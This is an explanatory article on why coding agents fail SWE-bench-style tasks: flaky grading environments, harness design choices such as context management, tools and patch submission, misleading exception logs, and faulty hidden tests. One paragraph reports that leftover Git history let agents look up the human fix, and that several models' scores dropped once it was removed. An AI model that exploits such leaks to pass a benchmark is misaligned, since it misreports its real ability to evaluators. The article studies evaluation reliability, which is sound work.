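Running the gold patches tests only the grading environment. It involves no agent, so it cannot show whether an agent would have enough memory to install its packages or enough time to finish. One run is also too few to find flaky tests. The Centre for Software Excellence showed this on FeatBench, a set of 156 tasks in which agents add features to Python projects. After some initial repairs, an average of 83.3% of the gold patches passed per run, but only 66 (42.3%) passed in all 20 runs.

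Before those repairs, 37.3% of FeatBench's gold patches passed on the group's machines, and GPT-5 scored 21.8%. The repairs raised GPT-5's score to 41.0%. Further work, including switching to a different evaluation system and choosing more suitable memory settings, raised the average gold-patch pass rate to 99.8% on 155 of the 156 tasks. Environment faults may well have caused most of the failures in the original FeatBench setup. On SWE-bench Verified, the gold-patch results from well-maintained machines rule out environment faults as the cause of most failures for an agent that scores 60%, at least for faults in the grading environment.

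## Failures of the software that connects the model to the repository

The agent harness can also cause a run to fail, even on a machine that grades every gold patch correctly. On each turn, the harness sends the model the issue, some instructions, a list of tools and the history of the run so far. The model usually replies with a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request in the container and adds the output to the history for the next turn. A run on SWE-bench often takes dozens of turns, and a harness error on any of them can spoil the run.

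Zhang and colleagues divide a harness into six interfaces. The table uses a similar division.

| Part of the harness | Its job | How it can lose a run |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Turns files and command output into text for the model | Cuts off the line that explains an error |
| Context management | Keeps the history short enough for the model to read | Lets the history overflow, or drops a detail the agent needs later |
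| Tool calls | Translates the model's requests into actions | Can't interpret a request in an unexpected format |
| Retries | Asks the model again after a bad reply or a lost connection | Gives up too soon, or repeats a step that can't work |
| Stopping | Ends the run | Ends it before the agent has edited anything, or far too late |
| Submission | Turns the agent's changes into a patch | Produces an empty patch or one that does not apply |

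### Running out of context

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can read at once. Every file the agent opens and every test log it produces takes up part of that window. To measure the effect, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose parts they could change one at a time, described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They ran it on all 500 Verified tasks with Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters).

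Without context management, a run ended in an error as soon as its history exceeded the model's context window. With a window of 32,000 tokens, this happened in 78.7% of runs on average, usually while the agent was still looking for the code it had to change. With 128,000 tokens, it happened in 8.7%.

Fan and colleagues then tried four ways of shortening the history, and all four prevented every overflow. The cheapest overall combined two methods. When the history filled 60% of the window, the harness replaced old tool outputs with short placeholders. If the history still filled 85%, the model summarised the oldest part. The agent could also request a removed output, but the models rarely did this, and the option did not raise their scores.

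The table shows the percentage of Verified tasks solved with no context management and with the combined method.

| Model | 32,000 tokens, none | 32,000 tokens, combined | 128,000 tokens, none | 128,000 tokens, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4 | 42.2 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 12.6 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

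With the small context window and no context management, the largest Nemotron model scored lowest. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that it was worse at software engineering than a model with about a twentieth of its parameters.

Overflows account for about 87% of the failures in that column, so a harness fault can cause most failures. But the setting is deliberately harsh, and with the larger window overflows cause only about a sixth of failures, even without any management.

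The number of overflows also overstates the number of passes lost. In the small window, preventing overflows eliminated this error in 78.7% of runs but raised the average success rate by only 35.7 percentage points. In the large window, it eliminated the error in 8.7% of runs and raised the success rate by 2.7 points. Most of the runs that no longer overflowed still failed, much like the runs in Anthropic's test that had crashed under tight memory limits.

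### Tool calls that the harness can't carry out

Some harnesses give the model separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, while others give it only a command line, usually Bash, where it must write every command itself. Fan and colleagues compared the two designs in the 128,000-token window and found that the better choice depended on the model.

| Model | Solved with the full set of tools | Solved with Bash only |
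|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% |

When the smallest model had only Bash, it kept calling unavailable tools that it had presumably learned to use in training. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its Bash-only runs ended after such a call, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. On SWE-bench, 32.8% of Mistral's Bash-only runs ended without an edit to any file, compared with 1.2% when it had the full set of tools.

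With the full set of tools, the harness also checked Python files for errors after each edit and required the agent to read a file before changing it. Some of the difference may come from these checks rather than from the tools themselves.

The result matters for SWE-bench's own "Bash Only" leaderboard, which runs every model with mini-SWE-agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the leaderboard's new results because they did not come from the companies that make the models. But a shared harness doesn't suit every model equally. In the test by Fan and colleagues, Mistral leads the largest Nemotron model by 2.8 points with the full set of tools but trails it by 24 points with Bash only. Mini-SWE-agent has its own prompts, so the effect on the leaderboard may be larger or smaller.

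### Stopping too early or too late

Many harnesses end a run when the model replies without a tool call, on the assumption that the agent has finished. But the model may only have paused to describe its next step.

Small additions to the harness can keep a weak model's runs from ending too early. Fan and colleagues tested a planning feature that asks the model to write a task plan at the start and shows it the current plan on every turn. Nemotron-3 30B solved 25.2% of Verified tasks with this feature and 13.6% without it. Without the plan, half of its runs ended within about five turns, and 68.6% ended before it had edited a file. The larger models' solve rates were 0.4 to 2.6 points higher without the plan. For the largest Nemotron model and Mistral, the plan mainly saved money by reducing repeated checks after the fix.

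Adding a plan and a reminder nearly doubled the score, so the lower figure understates how many of these bugs the model could fix, even though quitting after five turns is a weakness in a model.

Agents can also get stuck repeating the same command until they run out of time or turns. The harness in this study sent the model a reminder after five identical calls in a row, to give it a chance to recover, and ended the run after eight identical calls that had all failed. The cut-off mostly saves money, since an agent that has repeated the same error eight times is unlikely to solve the task.

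### Writing the patch by hand

Patch submission has the largest effect of any single part of the harness. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness also used for office work and web browsing. Their benchmark has 350 tasks in eight groups of programming languages, with 300 from the multilingual version of SWE-bench and 50 from a small subset of SWE-bench Verified.

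OpenClaw needs adapter software to connect it to the benchmark. With a bare adapter, the model had to write the patch as text. With the full adapter, the model edited the files using tools, and the benchmark's software then used Git to identify the changes. Both tests used GLM 5.1, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Adapter | Tasks solved | Patches that did not apply |
|---|---|---|
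| Bare | 19.3% | 69.1% |
| Full | 71.2% | Under 1.5% |

Malformed patches account for about 86% of GLM 5.1's failures with the bare adapter. On the tasks where its patch was well-formed, the model solved about 63%, not far below its score with the full adapter. It could evidently fix most of these bugs but could not reliably write the changes in the required format. Developers don't need this skill, because Git produces patches for them.

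The full adapter also collects the changed files after a timeout or crash, which preserves any bug fix the agent has already made.

A poorly prepared workspace can also help the agent. Zheng and colleagues found that the containers for the multilingual tasks still held the project's later Git history, including the human fix, which an agent could look up using the pull request number in the task description. After they removed this history, none of the eight models they tested in OpenClaw scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. Each result comes from one run, so the smallest drops could be due to chance.

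### Four harnesses crossed with four models

Testing one harness with one model can't show which of them caused a failure, so Zhang and colleagues ran four models in each of four harnesses (DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI). Each pairing made four attempts at each of the 45 Verified tasks that reviewers had expected to take a developer at least an hour, for 180 runs per pairing and 2,880 in total. The tasks, tool permissions and resource limits were the same throughout, but each harness kept its own prompts and its own way of running the agent loop.

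Besides the pass rate, they calculated a valid completion rate:

valid completion rate = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n, where Uᵢ = Nᵢ × Vᵢ

Here n is the number of runs. Nᵢ is 1 if run i ended normally and 0 otherwise. Vᵢ is 1 if the run left something the grader could judge, which on SWE-bench means a non-empty patch that applies to the code. A run counts only if both are 1, regardless of whether the patch is correct.

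Each cell in the table shows the percentage of runs that solved the task, followed by the valid completion rate in brackets.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1 (99.4) | 32.2 (99.4) | 35.6 (94.4) | 36.1 (99.4) |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 (47.8) | 62.8 (95.0) | 52.2 (87.2) | 30.6 (70.6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 (25.6) | 48.9 (95.0) | 42.2 (96.1) | 10.6 (39.4) |
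| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.0 (80.6) | 22.2 (88.9) | 25.0 (92.2) | 26.7 (98.3) |

MiniMax solved twice as many tasks in OpenCode as in Codex CLI, and Kimi solved more than four times as many. The harness can also change which model scores higher. MiniMax beat DeepSeek by 30.6 points in OpenCode but lost to it by 5.6 points in Codex CLI. The smaller gap amounts to only ten runs and may be chance, since Zhang and colleagues could not rule out chance for a five-point gap between two other systems on the same tasks, but MiniMax's large lead clearly disappeared in Codex CLI.

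The published rates also allow an estimate of how many failures were invalid runs. For some pairings the estimate is a range, because a few invalid runs solved the task and the paper doesn't identify the pairing for every one of them.

| Pairing | Failed runs | Invalid runs among them |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi in DeepAgents | 152 | 119–134 (78–88%) |
| MiniMax in DeepAgents | 124 | 84 (68%) |
| Kimi in Codex CLI | 161 | 94–109 (58–68%) |
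| MiniMax in Codex CLI | 125 | 53 (42%) |
| The other 12 pairings together | 1,386 | At most 133 (10%) |
| All 16 pairings | 1,948 | 498 (26%) |

Invalid runs therefore make up most of the failures in three of the 16 pairings and a large share in a fourth. In each of the other 12, they make up at most 27%, a difference that an average across all 16 would not show.

A run is also invalid if the harness works but the model gives up and stops normally without changing any code, because the patch is empty.

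### Faults that belong to a pairing

Kimi completed at least 95% of its runs validly in OpenCode and Pi CLI, and DeepSeek and Qwen did so for at least 98% of theirs in Codex CLI. Kimi's low completion rate in Codex CLI therefore does not mean that either the model or the tool is generally unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues measure such mismatches by comparing each pairing's actual rate with the rate expected if the model and harness had independent effects. The expected rate is the model's average plus the harness's average, minus the average of all pairings. For Kimi in Codex CLI, the expected rate was 64.0 + 76.9 − 81.8 = 59.1%, but the actual rate was 39.4%, almost 20 points lower.

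The runs also failed in different ways. In Codex CLI, Kimi used about 0.4 million tokens per run, a tenth of what it used in OpenCode, which suggests that many runs ended early. In DeepAgents, it used almost 9 million tokens per run and still usually failed to finish properly. DeepAgents recorded nearly twice as many `RuntimeError` failures with Kimi as with MiniMax, and none with Qwen.

Invalid runs explain only part of the gap between harnesses. MiniMax solved the task in 43% of its valid runs in Codex CLI. If its invalid runs had succeeded equally often, its score there would have risen from 30.6% to 43%, still almost 20 points below its score in OpenCode. The remaining gap must come from something else, such as the prompts, the tools or the way each harness manages context.

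The models did best on average in OpenCode across the paper's six benchmarks, but no harness was best on all of them. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over very long histories, MiniMax scored 87.0% in Codex CLI and 21.0% in OpenCode.

### Normal endings and correct answers

A model can have a high valid completion rate and a low pass rate. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 99.4% of its runs validly in three harnesses but never solved more than 36.1% of the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model, completed all 180 of its runs validly in DeepSeek's own harness, so crashes and broken patches can't explain the 53 runs that did not solve the task.

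Twenty-five runs in the main experiment ended abnormally but still count as passes because they solved the task. Ten of them used MiniMax in DeepAgents.

A run that ends normally does not prove that the harness worked well. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that takes place over several simulated days, Kimi completed 100% of its runs validly in Codex CLI and 99% in Pi CLI, but scored only 12 out of 100 in each. In OpenCode, it completed 88% validly and scored 70.

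Zhang and colleagues found that 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs and 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs had at least one reply in which Kimi's reasoning described an upcoming action but the reply contained neither a tool call nor text for the user. The model almost never responded again after such a reply. Pi CLI did not restart the model in these cases because it does so only after a different kind of error.

Within each of these two harnesses, the runs affected by the missing retry scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so something else must have caused most of the 58-point gap to OpenCode.

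### Why the gap is sometimes small

Zheng and colleagues found more consistent results when they ran three models in seven harnesses on their 350 tasks, three times each. The gap between the best and worst harness was 10.2 points for both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of the three. But the models ranked in the same order in every harness, and Hermes Agent was the best harness for all three.

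The comparison could still rank the weaker model higher if each model ran in a different harness. GLM 5.1 solved 73.1% of the tasks in Hermes Agent, while the stronger DeepSeek model solved 71.5% in GenericAgent.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found even smaller differences. It tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. Pass rates ranged from 38% to 50%. Changing the harness changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, and most of these differences could easily be due to chance. But with only 50 tasks, the study could have missed real differences. The confidence interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points.

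The harnesses may also have been more alike because Vats and Golev gave them almost the same instructions, including a shared guide to building, testing and debugging, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept each harness's own prompts. None of the pairings failed to finish as often as Kimi did in DeepAgents.

However, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, the harness that used the fewest. The two took a similar number of turns, so most of the gap comes from the amount of text per turn and perhaps from differences in how the harnesses count tokens. The gap could affect pass rates if an evaluator limits tokens or spending.

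The harness also affected how agents appeared to fail. With OpenHands, agents often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or reached the limit of 40 turns. OpenCode did not let the experimenters set a turn limit, so an agent that got stuck would run until the time limit. The same behaviour can therefore count as "out of turns" in one harness and as a timeout in another. Of the 167 failures in the study, only 6 were infrastructure errors, and another 20 were runs that hung.

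### The model's score or the pair's

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score reflects the whole system, not the model alone. They work at Tessl, a company that develops software for coding agents. Their main example is Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard range from 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. That gap is comparable to the gap between generations of models. A leaderboard that lists only the model's name can therefore attribute the harness's contribution to the model.

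The leaderboard is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because different companies submitted the entries and may have tuned their harnesses to the test. Such tuning can raise scores. Zheng and colleagues had a model analyze GenericAgent's results on their benchmark and then rewrite the harness, and the new version scored 2.8 to 6.6 points higher on the same tasks. They warn against treating this as a fair win over the other harnesses.

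One reply is that the combined score is the one that matters, because people always use a model inside some harness. Gorinova and colleagues agree that such scores are useful, but compare them to a test of a finished program, which can show that something is broken but not which part. They want leaderboards to record the exact versions of the model, harness and environment, and to require at least one extra result obtained by changing something other than the model.

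A stronger reply is that using tools well is part of software engineering ability. Human developers have to learn new tools and read error messages, and a model that works in only one harness is less useful than one that works in many. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a separate skill, harness-use capability, and recommend training models for it. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a high degree of this skill on their SWE-bench tasks, completing at least 94% of its runs validly in every harness.

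But this skill is different from the ability to fix bugs. DeepSeek V4 Flash finished reliably in every harness, yet in OpenCode MiniMax solved almost twice as many tasks. A single pass rate mixes the two abilities, and how much we can infer about a model from a failure depends on what the harness required it to do. Nemotron-3 30B called tools that weren't available, although its instructions were to do everything through Bash, so much of that failure is the model's fault. GLM 5.1's malformed patches are much weaker evidence about its engineering ability, because the model solved most of the same tasks once Git generated the patches.

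## What the names of exceptions in the logs reveal

An easy way to look for broken runs is to search the logs for exceptions. In Python, each exception has a type, such as `TypeError`, and usually a message. If the program has code to handle that type, it can recover and continue. Otherwise it stops and prints a traceback, which lists the function calls that led to the exception, followed by its type and message.

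An exception stops at most the program that raised it, and a SWE-bench run involves several programs.

| Where the exception occurs | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A script or test that the agent runs | The `UnboundLocalError` in the SymPy task | The model sees the traceback and the run continues |
| The agent harness | The harness can't interpret the model's reply | The harness asks again or the run ends |
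| The environment | Docker can't start the container | The run never starts, or the grader records an error |
| The hidden tests | A test calls a function that does not exist | The test fails, but the agent has already finished |

Few failed runs seem to end in a crash. In *SWE-Next* (2026), which builds tasks for agents from real repositories, 87.4% of the failures occurred when the agent ran out of allowed steps.

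### Exceptions while the agent is working

Chen and colleagues tested whether exceptions are associated with failure. They collected 3,977 trajectories and 3,931 test logs from eight agents that had joined the leaderboard between October 2024 and January 2025. Their software searched the output of the agents' commands for words ending in "Error:" and recorded each exception's type and message.

About half of the runs contained at least one exception. Agents solved the task in 54.6% of those runs and in 54.4% of the others. Individual agents varied more. Blackbox AI did 11 points worse in runs with exceptions, while MarsCode did 10 points better. The number of exceptions had a clearer relationship with success:

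| Exceptions in the run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4% |
| 1–2 | 58.6% |
| 3–5 | 54.9% |
| 6–10 | 52.1% |
| 11–15 | 37.2% |
| 16–20 | 28.0% |
| More than 20 | 22.6% |

This does not show that exceptions cause failure. A hard issue takes more attempts, each of which can raise an exception, and the agent is also more likely to fail on it. Runs with more exceptions did tend to have more steps (the correlation was 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Chen and colleagues say their analysis is not causal. Comparing runs by the same agent on the same task would be a better test.

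Runs with one or two exceptions may have done slightly better than runs with none because an agent that reproduces a reported crash before fixing it raises at least one.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, and human annotators checked them and decided the final labels. Visible signs of an error, including shell messages as well as exceptions, appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with such signs, agents reacted to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed runs did they react while the run could still be recovered.

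That gap probably overstates the difference in how agents behave. The annotators knew how each run ended when they marked the point of no return, and an agent that reaches this point early has less time to react. But the similar rates of 74% and 72% are enough to show that whether a trajectory contains an error is a weak predictor of its outcome.

### The most common and most persistent types

Chen and colleagues found 92 exception types, not counting generic ones. They studied the 32 that occurred on at least five tasks and with at least four agents. To find which were hardest to fix, they counted the distinct errors of each type that came up more than once in the same run. The table shows some of the results.

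| Exception | Typical meaning | Occurrences | Tasks affected | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ModuleNotFoundError` | Python can't find a package or file to import | 1,053 | 267 | 14% |
| `TypeError` | A value has the wrong type, or a call has the wrong arguments | 992 | 217 | 18% |
| `AttributeError` | An object lacks the requested part | 841 | 233 | 14% |
| `ImportError` | An import fails for some other reason | 462 | 183 | 18% |
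| `SyntaxError` | The code is not valid Python | 163 | 67 | 34% |
| Django's `IntegrityError` | A change would break a rule of the database | 168 | 14 | 58% |
| `OSError` | The operating system refuses a request | 32 | 6 | 71% |

The most common exception, `ModuleNotFoundError`, looks like an installation fault and occurred on more than half of the 500 tasks, but agents usually got past it the first time. `OSError` had the highest recurrence rate, at 71%, but this is based on only seven distinct errors. The rate for `IntegrityError`, 15 out of 26, is a little more reliable.

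Chen and colleagues also calculated how often runs with these recurring exceptions failed, and concluded that agents handle problems in the environment worse than ordinary bugs. The evidence for this is weak. Their highest failure rates, for `OSError` and database errors, come from groups of five to ten runs. In the larger group of 55 runs with `ImportError`, 23 failed (42%), which is slightly below the failure rate for all runs.

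Counting exception names can also mean counting the same error twice. The totals include 528 `OperationalError` exceptions from Django and 503 from SQLite, a database that Django often uses. Django re-raises a SQLite error as its own exception and keeps the original in the traceback, so the two figures probably include many of the same errors.

The counts may also be out of date. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that loops of failed edits made up 23.4% of GPT-4's failures in an early study but under 4% of recent models' failures, though the tasks were different.

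### Exceptions in the final tests

In the hidden tests, by contrast, 1,521 of the agents' 1,832 failures (83%) had a test log with a parsing or runtime error, meaning an exception other than `AssertionError`. In another 183 (10%), the only exception in the log was `AssertionError`, which Python raises when a condition the test checks is false.

The 83% includes ordinary unfixed bugs, so it can't be read as the share of runs that broke. Chen and colleagues describe the larger group as patches whose code can't run, which is too strong. In the SymPy task, an agent that fixed nothing would leave the original `UnboundLocalError` in the test log, and its patch would count as a runtime error. A test that passes a new argument to an unchanged function raises a `TypeError`, even if the function otherwise works.

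Some of the clearest environment faults had no recognised exception name. In 18 of the 56 failures that Chen and colleagues read by hand, the test environment had not started properly. In 16 more, a `SystemExit` had stopped the tests. Python uses this exception to close a program, and its name does not end in "Error". The 1,521 logs with named errors may include more environment faults, since a lost network connection raises an exception with an ordinary name.

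Chen and colleagues looked for errors that appeared both in a trajectory and in the later test log. `ModuleNotFoundError` appeared in both nine times, across all eight agents but only two tasks, which suggests that the tasks or their environments were responsible. `TypeError` appeared in both ten times, across four agents and nine tasks, as one would expect from separate programming mistakes.

### One `ImportError`, three possible causes

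The task pylint-4551, from OpenAI's 2026 audit of Verified, shows how an exception's name can mislead. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a project's classes. In the issue, a user asks for pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user would like the diagram to show `a : String`.

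The hidden test file imports three functions from pyreverse, including `get_annotation`. The human developers wrote this function as part of their fix, but the issue never mentions it. Many valid solutions make the diagrams correct without defining a function of that name.

The test tool has to load the test file before it can run any tests. With one of these solutions, loading stops at the import line, and the log shows "ImportError while importing test module" with a hint to check that the test modules have valid names. None of the tests in the file run, so the grader counts every required test in that file as failed.

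The last line of the traceback rules out a broken installation, which someone who saw only the exception type might suspect. The line reads `cannot import name 'get_annotation' from 'pylint.pyreverse.utils'`, followed by the path to the file. Python found the right file, but the function wasn't in it.

Two other faults could produce an `ImportError` at the same point. If the container lacked a package that pylint needs, Python would raise a `ModuleNotFoundError`, which is a subtype of `ImportError`, and the test tool would print the same heading above it. An outdated package could produce the same "cannot import name" wording. The agent could also have broken working code by deleting or renaming `get_visibility`, an existing function that the test file imports on the same line.

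Two checks separate these causes:

| Cause | Does the gold patch pass on this machine? | Was the missing name in the original code? |
|---|---|---|
| The test needs a name that the issue does not mention | Yes | No |
| A package is missing or outdated | No | Not relevant |
| The agent removed a function | Yes | Yes |

As a general approach, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the grader and the environment before blaming the agent for a failure, and rerunning the same work with one part changed to see whether the failure persists.

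An agent's own error can also look like an environment fault. In a Terminal-Bench run that Zhao and colleagues describe, Gemini had to create the directory `/srv/shared`. Its container did not have `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights, so the shell printed "sudo: not found". Gemini's second command would run `sudo` only if creating the directory succeeded, so the same message now meant that the directory existed. Gemini instead concluded that it lacked permission and built the directory elsewhere. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which classifies failures across many agent benchmarks, does not count an apparent environment problem as one if the agent caused it with a wrong command or path.

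### How catch-all labels arise

Sometimes the log doesn't contain a specific exception name. A harness may run the agent inside code that catches every exception and raises a single generic one, such as `RuntimeError("agent failed")`. Python can attach the original exception to the new one, but a results file that stores only the final type omits the original. A full disk, a lost connection and a bug in the harness then look identical.

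Commercial tools also report different failures as the same error. Warp makes a terminal with AI agents, and its help page *Agent process failed* describes one error that covers a nonzero exit code, a crash inside the agent, and the operating system killing the process for using too much memory.

The exception names in MASEval, a software library for testing agents, are meant to show what caused a failure. According to MASEval's *Exception Handling*, a tool should raise an `AgentError` if the agent gives it invalid input, and an `EnvironmentError` if the input was valid but the tool then failed. Exceptions from the agent's own software stay generic and get the status `unknown_execution_error`, according to MASEval's *Exceptions*. The name `EnvironmentError` can also confuse readers, because in standard Python it is another name for `OSError`.

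These labels can change the score. MASEval recommends that evaluators count only an `AgentError` against the agent and leave other errors out of the total. In its example, excluding eight of 100 tasks raises the pass rate from 60% to 65.2% (60 out of 92). As with the grader's errors, these exclusions can inflate the score of an agent that crashed on the hardest tasks, unless the evaluator reruns those tasks, as MASEval also suggests. The rule also excludes timeouts. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, instead counts timeouts as failures and uses "error" only for attempts in which the harness failed before the agent could start.

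Marin, an open project that develops language models, handles unknown exception names more strictly. It takes its list of names from Harbor, a program for running agent benchmarks. According to Marin's *Harbor evaluation*, if a name is on the list but has no scoring rule, Marin leaves the attempt ungraded. If the name isn't on the list, the whole evaluation fails and is classed as an infrastructure failure. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a renamed exception from changing the score unnoticed.

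### When the order of the rules decides the label

A run can hit the turn limit, raise an exception and still pass the tests, so an evaluator who wants one label per run has to choose which of these takes priority. Vats and Golev checked for an exception first and, if they found one, labeled the run by the exception's type. Otherwise, they checked whether the agent had solved the task, then whether it had reached the turn limit, and then whether it had declared itself finished.

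With the OpenHands harness, 17 runs reached the limit of 40 turns, but only 12 are labelled "MAX_TURNS". The other five were labelled "HANG" because they also raised an exception. A run with the Goose harness that failed during set-up has the same label, so reducing the number of "hangs" would mean dealing with at least two unrelated problems.

The order of the rules probably also caused some successful runs to be labelled as failures. The study's pass rates imply 139 solved runs, but its table of labels lists only 133. Most likely, the other six raised an exception but still passed the tests. The 167 labelled failures would then include these six runs, and the true number of failures would be 161.

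An ordered list works better if the first rule requires more than the presence of an exception. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) sorted 1,100 failed SWE-bench Verified runs into five categories and also gave each run the first label that fitted. But their first category, a breakdown between the model, the harness and the environment, applied only if the run had not recovered and the fault had prevented a fix or a valid submission. Software collected evidence from the logs, and two Claude models read it and chose a label.

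This takes more judgement, and the two models agreed on only 784 of the runs. Their kappa was 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A fixed rule based on exception names would always give the same answer, but that answer could be wrong, as the "HANG" label shows.

### What a log needs to contain

To make the cause of a failure recoverable, an evaluator needs to keep at least the following:

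- The complete traceback, including any original exception behind a generic one, and the part of the system that raised it.
- Separate entries for each fact about the ending: whether there was an exception, whether the agent reached a limit, whether it submitted a patch and whether the tests passed.
- Exit codes and memory use, since a program that the operating system kills may have no chance to print a traceback.
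- The patch, the test script and the result of the gold patch on the same machine. Without the test's import line and the text of the issue, nobody could explain the failure in pylint-4551.
- The versions of the harness, the container image and the installed packages.

The log also has to include commands that raised no exception. Zhao and colleagues describe another run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. Its command to enter the repository left it in the wrong directory and printed nothing. GPT-5 built the whole site there, and the first error, "not a git repository", appeared 21 steps after the mistake. Someone who saw only that error in the log would suspect a problem with Git.

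Even a good log does not always show why a run failed. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which tests agents over several rounds of changes to the same program, uses a language model to identify the cause of each failure from the test output, exit code, test script and parts of the reference solution. The model must answer "unknown" if this evidence is not enough. The benchmark's developers relabelled 50 of the single-round failures by hand and agreed with the model on all of them.

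## Tests that reject correct patches or accept wrong ones

A correct patch can fail even when the machine and the harness work properly, as pylint-4551 shows. The hidden tests come from the pull request that fixed the issue, so whoever wrote them already knew the fix.

Developers write such tests to confirm that one change works and to catch later changes that break it. A test can call a new function by name, compare an error message word for word or expect results in a certain order, because the code is already written when the test runs. The tests may also cover other issues fixed in the same pull request, or a decision that the maintainers reached in discussion. This does no harm in the project, where nobody uses the tests to judge a competing fix, but a benchmark does use them that way. Grading the gold patch can't expose the problem, because the tests were written to fit that patch.

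### Four kinds of faulty task

OpenAI sorted the faults it found in SWE-bench Pro into four main categories, which also suit the older benchmarks.

Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt does not specify. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give the example of django-16667, in which a date field crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The issue requires only that the crash be fixed, but the test accepts only the output `0-0-0`. A patch fails if it returns the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates.

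Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer. The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which finds every x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is one of the answers, but according to the issue in the prompt, SymPy misses it. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` does not return 0. The merged pull request also fixed two other issues with the function, and its tests cover all three. In its own runs, OpenAI saw models correctly fix the bug described in the prompt but fail the tests for the other two issues.

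Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a new cache (a store of recent results). The tests cover only error cases, so a cache that never saves or returns anything would pass.

A misleading prompt can lead the agent to write code that the tests reject. In pylint-4661, the issue is a request for Pylint to follow a standard for where programs keep their files, and it names the folder `~/.local/share`. The test passes only if Pylint uses the folder for cached files instead. None of the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved this task.

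Low-coverage tests cause false positives, while the other three faults mostly cause false negatives. Strict tests and underspecified prompts are hard to tell apart, since adding a sentence to the prompt can often fix both. Aggarwal and Hu treat them as one fault.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

OpenAI audited the 138 Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the task description didn't mention, as in sympy-18199. Another 5.1% had various other problems.

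The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved every time, and a model can pass an unfair test if it happens to make the choice the test requires.

These faults survived the screening that created Verified. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the annotators flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for underspecified issues. But they judged each task from its text and code, and could not easily foresee every reasonable fix. Strong agents later produced many of the fixes the annotators had missed.

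### METR's much lower estimate

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, got a very different result while studying whether maintainers would merge patches that pass the grader. As a side check, it gave maintainers 31 patches that had failed the grader, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found that the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%).

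The choice of tasks could account for much of the difference. A strong model given 64 attempts will usually solve a hard task at least some of the time if the tests are fair, but it may keep failing a task whose tests reject its correct fixes. Selecting tasks that o3 often failed therefore produces a set with a larger share of faulty ones. METR took its issues from a sample of 95 that were about as difficult for models as Verified overall. It also included older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which write more incorrect patches.

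Aggarwal and Hu's results show how strong this selection effect can be. They used two language models to flag tasks with overly strict tests and grouped the tasks by how many of the top 30 submissions had solved them. The models flagged 85% of the tasks that no submission had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of submissions had solved.

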